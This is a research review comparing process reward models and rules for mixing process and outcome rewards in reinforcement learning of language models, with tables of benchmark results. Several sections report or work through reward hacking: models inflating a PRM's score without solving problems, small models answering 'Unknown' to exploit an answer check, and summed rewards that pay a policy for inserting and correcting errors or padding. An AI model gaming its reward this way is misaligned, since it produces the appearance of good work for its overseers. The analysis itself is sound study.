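An error lowers the forecast, but the drop doesn't limit how far a correction can raise it again. The final score is the last forecast, as under the last-step rule. One of Nikulkov's examples suggests that this can be too lenient. A response to a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers gives 10 instead of 8, then continues correctly with 13, 21 and 34. The score falls sharply at the 10 and partly recovers afterwards, although the response never corrects the mistake. A forecast can reasonably rise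 as the risk of further errors passes, so a rise doesn't mean that an earlier error has been corrected.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, the ordinary reward model picked the better response 51.1% of the time when it saw only the first half of each. The new training raised this to 84.7%, while accuracy on complete responses barely changed, from 92.6% to 92.5%. In the ablation, each penalty helped on its own, but less than the two combined. The lookahead penalty, which links scores to the final score, gave 77.9% at the weight used in the main experiment, and the smoothness penalty, which links the scores of neighbouring tokens, gave 61.1%.

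A version trained on mathematical solutions, with labels only for whether the final answer was right, scored 44.9 on ProcessBench. That is slightly above the 42.1 of Skywork-PRM-7B, which had step labels, but far below the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The forecasts are also too cautious: the final score is usually higher than a high forecast and lower than a low one. They are still good enough to replace the separate value model that some reinforcement learning methods use. In Nikulkov's test, replacing it cut peak GPU memory by 27% and time per training step by 19%, with similar scores from an independent reward model.

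### A hierarchy of questions about one step

PathFinder-PRM, the model in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, is also called "hierarchical", but it lacks the HRM's coarse level, which scores longer pieces of the solution. Its hierarchy is the order of two passes over each step. The first pass predicts whether the step contains a mathematical error, such as bad arithmetic, and whether it contains a consistency error, such as a contradiction of an earlier step. The second pass uses those two predictions to score the step.

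The training labels distinguish neutral steps from negative ones, which the HRM's labels combine. A neutral step in PRM800K is labeled free of both kinds of error but gets a failing final score because it makes no progress. For a negative step, another language model identifies the type of error.

Repairs could be a problem for this design. The step "17 × 4 is 68, so 408" is correct but contradicts the previous step, which used 78, so the first pass might report a consistency error. PRM800K has so few repairs that the model could hardly learn to make an exception for them, and the paper doesn't test whether it does.

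The ablations remove parts of the hierarchy. The search column gives average accuracy over six test sets when the PRM chooses among eight candidates for each step.

| Version | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Step-level search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two error types, then the score | 69.5 | 67.7 | 48.3% |
| One combined error label, then the score | 67.0 | 67.3 | 45.4% |
| Score only | 67.6 | 64.9 | 45.5% |

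Asking about errors first improves error detection by 2 to 3 points. The gain in search over the score-only version is less convincing, because it comes from three extra problems on each of two small competition sets. On the other four sets, the full model is slightly worse on average.

The paper's claim that PathFinder-PRM beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in search, by 48.3% to 46.8%, depends on one test set, College MATH. Without it, Qwen's PRM leads by 48.3% to 46.9%. PathFinder-PRM scores 55.0% on College MATH, while the PRMs whose results the paper takes from earlier work score between 35.5% and 41.0%. Even a perfect choice among eight complete solutions would give only 47.5% there. The paper's own ablated versions also score 53.5%, which suggests that the test problems or the grading differed from those in the earlier work.

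The table compares these designs with the HRM. CFPRM would have the same entries as the HRM, except that its merged pieces can be longer than two steps.

| Design | Coarse part | How it joins the fine part | Can a later step offset an earlier error? | Evidence for the coarse part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRM | Pairs of consecutive steps | Extra training examples | The correction can score well; the total depends on the aggregation rule | Beats a PRM trained on fewer examples |
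| ReasonFlux-PRM | Success rate of the solution's strategy | Weighted sum | Yes, in the total | Weight varied but never set to zero |
| BiRM | Estimated chance of a correct answer | Weighted sum | Partly, through the forecast | 1.1 to 2.6 points over the better single signal |
| Contrastive mutual information | Monte Carlo score of the first step | Each step gets one kind of label | The correction can score well; the error's score stays | About 1 to 2 points |
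| Temporally coherent reward modelling | Score of the complete response | Earlier scores learn to predict it | Yes, and the score may recover without a correction | Much better judgement of half-finished responses |
| PathFinder-PRM | None | Error types inform the step score | No, and a correction may look inconsistent | Not applicable |

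## What happens when a combined score is used to train a model?

Wang and colleagues never used the HRM as a reward in reinforcement learning. Training is a harder test than search because search only selects among steps the policy model would write anyway, while training changes what the model writes. If a corrected error earns a good reward, training may produce more corrections, more errors to correct, or both.

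### A data analyst trained with an HRM

*Datarus-R1* describes a system that did use an HRM this way. Its policy model has 14 billion parameters and analyzes data by writing code, running it, reading the output and revising its approach. Such analyses often have no single answer that a script could check, so the HRM had to score the content.

This HRM scores single steps, for example by whether the code ran and whether the reasoning is sound. It also scores longer sequences. A sequence gets a negative label only if it ends in an error, so a corrected error is not penalized at the sequence level.

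The other part of the reward concerns format, such as whether the model opens each step with the right tag. The weights change during training. After step $t$ of $T$,

$$\lambda_{\text{format}} = \frac{1+\cos(\pi t/T)}{2}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{HRM}} = 1-\lambda_{\text{format}}.$$

Format has all the weight at the start, half at the midpoint and about 2% when training is 90% complete. The idea is that the model learns the structure first and then keeps it while improving the content. (The paper also mentions a small format reward that remains at the end, but the formula gives zero.)

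The trained model, Datarus, scored 70.1% on AIME 2024 and 66.2% on AIME 2025. DeepCoder-14B, a model of the same size, scored 63.7% and 51.2%, and the larger QwQ-32B scored 76.2% and 66.2%. Datarus also used 18% to 49% fewer tokens per problem than the comparison models.

None of this can be attributed to the HRM, because the paper reports no ablation that isolates it. Before reinforcement learning, the model had already been fine-tuned on worked analyses, some of which showed a failure and its correction. Filtering out repetitive reasoning had shortened the training examples by 40%, and a separate penalty discouraged long answers, so the drop in token use has at least two other possible causes. The paper also doesn't report how often the model made and corrected errors before and after reinforcement learning, which would show whether giving clean and corrected work the same label had made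 the model more error-prone.

### Ways of joining outcome and process rewards

Datarus-R1 mixes an HRM with a format reward. More often, researchers mix a process score with a check of the final answer, and most of them train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the policy model writes a group of $G$ solutions with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$. Each solution then gets an advantage,

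$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely.

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is common on hard problems. In a group of eight solutions that each have a 5% chance of being right, all eight are wrong 66% of the time. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters produced no right solutions on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, and that the figure was still 39.9% after one pass of GRPO training. A process score can rank wrong solutions by how good their steps are, so their rewards differ and the model can still learn from the problem.

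The simplest way to add one is a weighted sum. If $O$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $P$ is a process score between 0 and 1,

$$R = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)\,O.$$

As long as $\lambda$ is at most 0.5, a wrong solution can't get a higher combined score than a right one. At $\lambda = 0.9$, it can if its process score is more than 0.11 higher. Zou and colleagues reported gains from reinforcement learning with a broadly similar reward, which added their ReasonFlux-PRM score to an answer check.

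Another option is to use the process score only when the answer check provides no information. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, set the reward of solution $i$ to

$$R_i = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if its format is wrong,}\\ O_i & \text{if any solution in the group is right,}\\ P_i & \text{if none is right.}\end{cases}$$

Zhong and colleagues score each step without training a reward model. They give the policy model the right answer and have it write a reference solution. A step then scores well if the text up to that step makes the rest of the reference solution more probable. When they combine the step scores, they give later steps more weight, to allow a "grace period" in which the model can explore and correct early missteps. An early error that the model later corrects therefore lowers the combined score less than an error near the end.

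VeriGate uses nearly the same condition but gives each step its own credit. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, it is ordinary GRPO. When every answer is wrong, it takes the PRM's scores $r_{i,k}$ for the steps of solution $i$ and adds up the scores from each step to the end:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)}.$$

Here $S_i$ is the number of steps, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group. Each step gets credit for its own quality and for the quality of the steps that follow it.

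Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, put the gate the other way round. Their reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.8P + 0.2 & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

where $P$ is 1 if the whole reasoning trace matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

The two gates address different weaknesses of the answer check. P2S and VeriGate help with problems the model can't yet solve, but in a mixed group they still give full credit to a right answer reached by bad reasoning, such as the face mask solution described earlier. Zhu and colleagues' reward gives that solution only 0.2, but it doesn't help when every answer to a problem is wrong.

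### Does the mixing rule matter?

VeriGate's ablations on the 1.5B model provide the clearest evidence for a gate. The table averages the reported accuracies over six mathematics test sets.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Answer check only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of PRM step scores only | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM step scores, gated | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit without the gate | 21.7% |
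| VeriGate without summing over later steps | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Training on the product of the PRM's scores gave very poor results, but adding the gate to this crude reward recovered almost 17 points. VeriGate's finer step credit added about one more. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using the gate to decide when to trust the PRM.

The gain over ordinary GRPO is 3.0 percentage points for the 1.5B model and 1.6 for a 7B model. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these headline figures are averages of relative gains, which make the improvement look larger. About two of the 3.0 points come from AMC, a small competition set. Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that uses only the answer check, averages 26.6% in the same table.

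In the experiments without a gate, the PRM's score on hard problems rose quickly during training on the product reward, while the share of right answers hardly changed. Agrawal and colleagues then scored the results with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd's. The model trained on the product reward averaged 0.51 on the PRM used in training and 0.03 on the second one. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models got fewer than 2% of the answers right, so VeriGate reduced reward hacking without solving the problems. Wrong solutions with high PRM scores also tended to be longer and have more steps.

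The product reward worked much better when the researchers trained only on problems for which GRPO had produced no right answers. It reached 36.4% on MATH500, up from 14.2% with the full training set. On the same restricted set, VeriGate reached 35.0% and the answer check alone reached 20.0%. A flawed PRM seems to help when there is no other training signal, but it can do harm if it replaces a good one.

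Besides using a PRM, another remedy for groups in which every solution fails is to insert a known correct solution into each group, so that at least one member has a positive advantage. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* on price puzzles, half of which had no answer because a necessary fact was missing. With GRPO alone, three small models all learned to reply "Unknown" every time, which was right for exactly half of the puzzles. With the inserted solutions, their accuracy was 60.6%, 65.7% and 99.3%. The method requires a worked solution for every training problem. The failure of plain GRPO here also shows that a model can exploit an answer check even when the check makes no mistakes.

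Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ConsensusBench*, compare mixing rules directly. Their process score doesn't come from a PRM. They collected correct solutions from several large models and had one of those models extract the intermediate results that the solutions shared, such as an equation or the value of a subproblem. The process score $P$ is the share of these results that appears in a new solution, which a program determines by matching text. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant of it, under three rules:

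- a weighted sum, $0.5\,O + 0.5\,P$;
- the maximum, $\max(O, P)$, so that the process score counts only for wrong answers;
- two stages, with only $P$ in the first epoch and only $O$ afterwards.

The table shows accuracy on their test set of 1,707 problems.

| Model and algorithm | Outcome only | Weighted sum | Maximum | Two stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B, GRPO | 73.4% | 70.3% | 74.7% | 73.2% |
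| 1.7B, DAPO | 75.4% | 76.1% | 76.7% | 73.0% |
| 4B, GRPO | 83.0% | 84.7% | 84.5% | 78.2% |
| 4B, DAPO | 84.1% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| 8B, GRPO | 81.7% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 89.2% |
| 8B, DAPO | 85.1% | 85.2% | 88.6% | 89.7% |

Yan and colleagues emphasise the two-stage rule, which has the highest accuracies in the table. But it beats the outcome reward in only three of the six rows and scores nearly 5 points lower in one row. The maximum is safer because it beats the outcome reward in all six, by 2.4 points on average. The weighted sum gains 0.6 points on average. Differences of about a point are within the test set's sampling error, so the main evidence for the maximum is its consistency and its larger gains with the 8B model.

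The maximum also lengthens responses less than the weighted sum does. Under the weighted sum, a correct solution can get more reward by mentioning more of the expected results, whereas under the maximum it already has the full reward. On the hardest MATH500 problems, the 4B model's average response length was 1,761 with the outcome reward, 2,428 with the maximum and 5,755 with the weighted sum. A weakness of the maximum is that it gives a wrong solution containing every expected result a reward of 1, the same as a correct one. The group-level rules in P2S and VeriGate avoid this because they ignore the process score when any solution in the group is correct.

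P2S provides a smaller comparison on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. Its outcome-first rule averaged 70.7% across three automatic judges, compared with 69.9% for plain addition of the two rewards. With 2,000 test questions and one training run, that difference could easily be chance. The weighting of later steps mattered more. When Zhong and colleagues replaced it with a simple average, accuracy fell to 68.0%, slightly below the 68.4% they got with no process reward.

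### How much weight should the process get?

Three groups have varied the outcome weight while keeping the rest of the reward fixed, and their results seem to disagree. In ConsensusBench, a 4B model trained only on the process score had the best coverage of intermediate results, at 79.8%, but the worst accuracy, at 65.0%. Giving the outcome a weight of 0.1 raised accuracy to 84.4%. Accuracy was highest, at 86.8%, with an outcome weight of 0.6, and training on the outcome alone gave 84.1%.

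Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found the opposite for accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K. Their process reward is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Accuracy was 63.7% with the process reward alone and 53.8% with the outcome reward alone. Mixtures with process weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gave accuracies of 61.1%, 57.4% and 49.3%.

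The two process rewards measure different things, which may explain the conflict. A GSM8K reference solution includes the calculation that produces the answer, so matching all its steps usually means getting the answer too. In ConsensusBench, a model can collect the intermediate results without stating a final answer. The small model also has more to gain from frequent feedback, because many of its groups would contain no right answer.

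Palandye and colleagues also had a language model check the reasoning on 45 of the test questions. A reasoning trace counted as valid if it had no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces | Difference in length from the reference, in steps | Steps matching the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 33.1% | 0.56 | 3.0 | 0.79 |
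| Outcome only | 53.8% | 0.40 | 3.6 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 process, 0.1 outcome | 61.1% | 0.60 | 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 0.22 | 6.5 | 0.64 |

The process-only model has the most correct answers but the worst reasoning. Its traces often repeat steps, or digress and then return to the correct calculation. According to the paper's abstract, this model's reasoning is more valid and closer to the reference in length, but the table shows the reverse on both counts. The gap between 0.22 and 0.60 is about four standard errors even with 45 questions, although each figure comes from a single training run. Adding a small outcome reward lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and apparently prevented the large drop in validity.

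The process-only model also has the lowest share of steps matching the reference, which is odd because its reward was supposed to increase that share. The program that computed the reward may have counted steps differently from the evaluation. If so, the result is better evidence about that program than about process rewards in general.

Zhu and colleagues varied the process weight inside their gate, so a wrong answer earned nothing even at a weight of 1. Their policy model has only 107 million parameters, and they trained it from scratch on stories about people who own, lend, break and repair objects. In deductive tasks, the model followed the events forward to find, for example, who has an object at the end, and in abductive tasks it reasoned backwards to find a missing event.

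Training with no process reward made the model worse at abductive tasks. A process weight of 0.2 was enough to fix this, and deductive tasks improved most at 0.8. The scoring partly explains these gains, because Zhu and colleagues count a solution as correct only if both its trace and its answer match. Adding a reward for matching traces trains the model on both criteria, whereas an outcome reward alone trains it only on the answer. Each result also comes from only one training run.

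Together, the sweeps suggest keeping some outcome reward in the combined score. They don't identify a best weight, and there is no reason to expect one weight to suit every process score.

### When an error pays

Suppose a PRM gives 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one, and the training reward is the sum. A solution with three right steps earns 3. If the policy model inserts an error after the first step, corrects it and then continues as before, the scores are 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and the solution earns 4. The error earns nothing, but it lets the model earn an extra point by correcting it.

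A PRM that rejects everything after the first error doesn't create this incentive. It would score the same solution 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, for a total of 1. The incentive arises only when the PRM can give credit for a correction, which the HRM was designed to do.

Adding true but trivial steps is an easier way to exploit a sum than making deliberate errors. Two such steps would bring the total to 5. The HRM prevents this because its training labels mark harmless steps that make no progress as negative. But it could still give a correction a high score, so making an error and then correcting it could be one of the few kinds of padding that increase the sum of the HRM's scores.

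The table compares several rewards on four solutions. In the third, two trivial steps follow three useful ones, and the PRM marks both as right. In the last, the model never corrects the error and the answer is wrong. The progress row assumes that the estimated chance of success starts at 0.5.

| Reward | 1, 1, 1 | Error and correction: 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | Padding: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Uncorrected error: 1, 0, 0 |
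| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of step scores | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Mean of step scores | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Minimum step score | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zhu and colleagues' gated reward | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Progress (change in estimated success) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With the mean, the error lowers the score, but the model also has an incentive to add steps, because once a solution contains a wrong step, each additional right step raises the mean. This may partly explain why Palandye and colleagues' process-only model wrote such long solutions, since its reward was the share of steps that were right.

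Zhu and colleagues' reward penalizes corrections the most. In their deductive tasks, a trace with an extra step doesn't match the reference, so a solution that corrects its own error gets the same 0.2 as one that reaches the right answer by luck. That may be acceptable in a synthetic world with one right sequence of events, but in ordinary mathematics it would discourage a model from checking its work.

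VeriGate is vulnerable to the problem because it sums the scores from each step to the end. Suppose both final answers in a group are wrong, and the PRM scores one solution 1, 1, 1 and the other 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The sums are 3, 2, 1 for the first solution and 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 for the second, with a mean of 2.4. The erroneous step has a sum of 3, which is above the mean, so it gets a positive advantage and training makes it more likely. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages don't change if the policy model shifts or rescales every sum for a problem by the same amount, but the proof doesn't cover adding steps to one solution. The gate limits the damage by using these sums only when every answer in the group is wrong.

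None of these studies counts how often a model makes an error and then corrects it over the course of training, so the only evidence for the incentive so far is the arithmetic of the combined score. Counting these corrected errors would be fairly easy with a PRM that marks both the error and the correction.

### Rewarding progress

The gain from inserted errors disappears if a step earns the change in the estimated chance of success. Let $V_t$ be that chance after step $t$, and $V_0$ the chance at the start. The reward for step $t$ is

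$$r_t = V_t - V_{t-1},$$

and the rewards for the whole solution add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_t - V_{t-1}) = V_T - V_0,$$

because every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

Suppose that, in calculating 17 × 24, the chance of success is 0.7 at the start, 0.75 after the first step, 0.5 after the error "340 + 78 = 418" and 1 after the correction. If each step's reward is the change in the chance of success, the three steps earn 0.05, −0.25 and 0.5, for a total of 0.3. A solution that correctly writes "340 + 68 = 408" as its second step earns 0.05 and 0.25, also a total of 0.3. The totals match because the correction's 0.5 equals the 0.25 lost to the error plus the 0.25 that a correct second step would have earned.

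So an error that is later corrected neither raises nor lowers a solution's total reward. Every solution that ends with a right answer gets a total of $1-V_0$. Since $V_0$ is the same for all solutions to a problem, GRPO subtracts it out when it compares their totals, leaving only the outcome reward. Any benefit from progress rewards must therefore come from how they distribute credit among the steps.

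If each step is credited with only its own change, the error gets −0.25 and the correct alternative gets 0.25, so training favours the correct one. Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with all the changes from that point on. The error then gets −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25, the same as the correct alternative, so training doesn't favour either.

Two implementation details can bring back the extra reward for a solution with an error. If a system rewards improvements but ignores declines, the solution with the error receives 0.55 and the clean one 0.3. If $V_T$ comes from a learned model instead of an answer check, the policy model can raise its total by writing an ending that looks convincing.

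Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Rewarding Progress*. They add a multiple of each step's progress to the ordinary outcome-based credit, and they estimate the progress with a different model, which they call the prover. If the policy model served as its own prover, the extra term would do little. Let $Q$ be the policy model's chance of success after a step and $V$ its chance before it. Then

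$$Q + \alpha(Q-V) = (1+\alpha)\,Q - \alpha V.$$

$V$ doesn't depend on which step the model chooses next, so on average it doesn't affect the direction of training. Only a larger multiple of the outcome signal remains.

A useful prover's success has to depend on the quality of the step, so the prover can't be so weak that it always fails or so strong that it always succeeds. A very strong prover would correct "340 + 78 = 418" almost every time, so the measured loss from the error and the measured gain from the correction would both be tiny. Setlur and colleagues found that a prover weaker than the policy model can still help it improve. Their method was more than 6% more accurate than training on an ORM, and it needed only a fifth to a sixth of the samples to reach the same accuracy.

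### Crediting the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, keep ordinary PRM scores and replace the sum with a minimum. The credit for step $t$ is the lowest score from that step to the end:

$$G_t = \min_{k \ge t} r_k.$$

For the solution scored 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the credits are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The error gets no credit, while the correction and the steps after it get full credit, because each step's credit is the lowest score from that step onward. If the model had left the error uncorrected, with scores of 1, 0, 0, all the credits would be 0. This step-by-step minimum rewards a correction without rewarding the error, which a single minimum for the whole solution can't do. Extra trivial steps don't earn anything, since they can't raise a minimum.

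A drawback is that correct steps before an error also lose their credit. In the example, the first step is correct but gets 0 because of what follows it. The method also depends on how the PRM scores corrections. If the PRM rejects every step after an error, the correction gets 0, and training does not favor correcting the error over carrying it forward.

Cheng and colleagues report that training with the summed scores collapsed almost immediately. Training with the minimum score matched the performance of training on checked answers in about 30% as many steps. Their best model, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also used answer checks for a tenth of the training problems and averaged 53.3% over five test sets. They found that adding these checks reduced reward hacking further than using the minimum alone.
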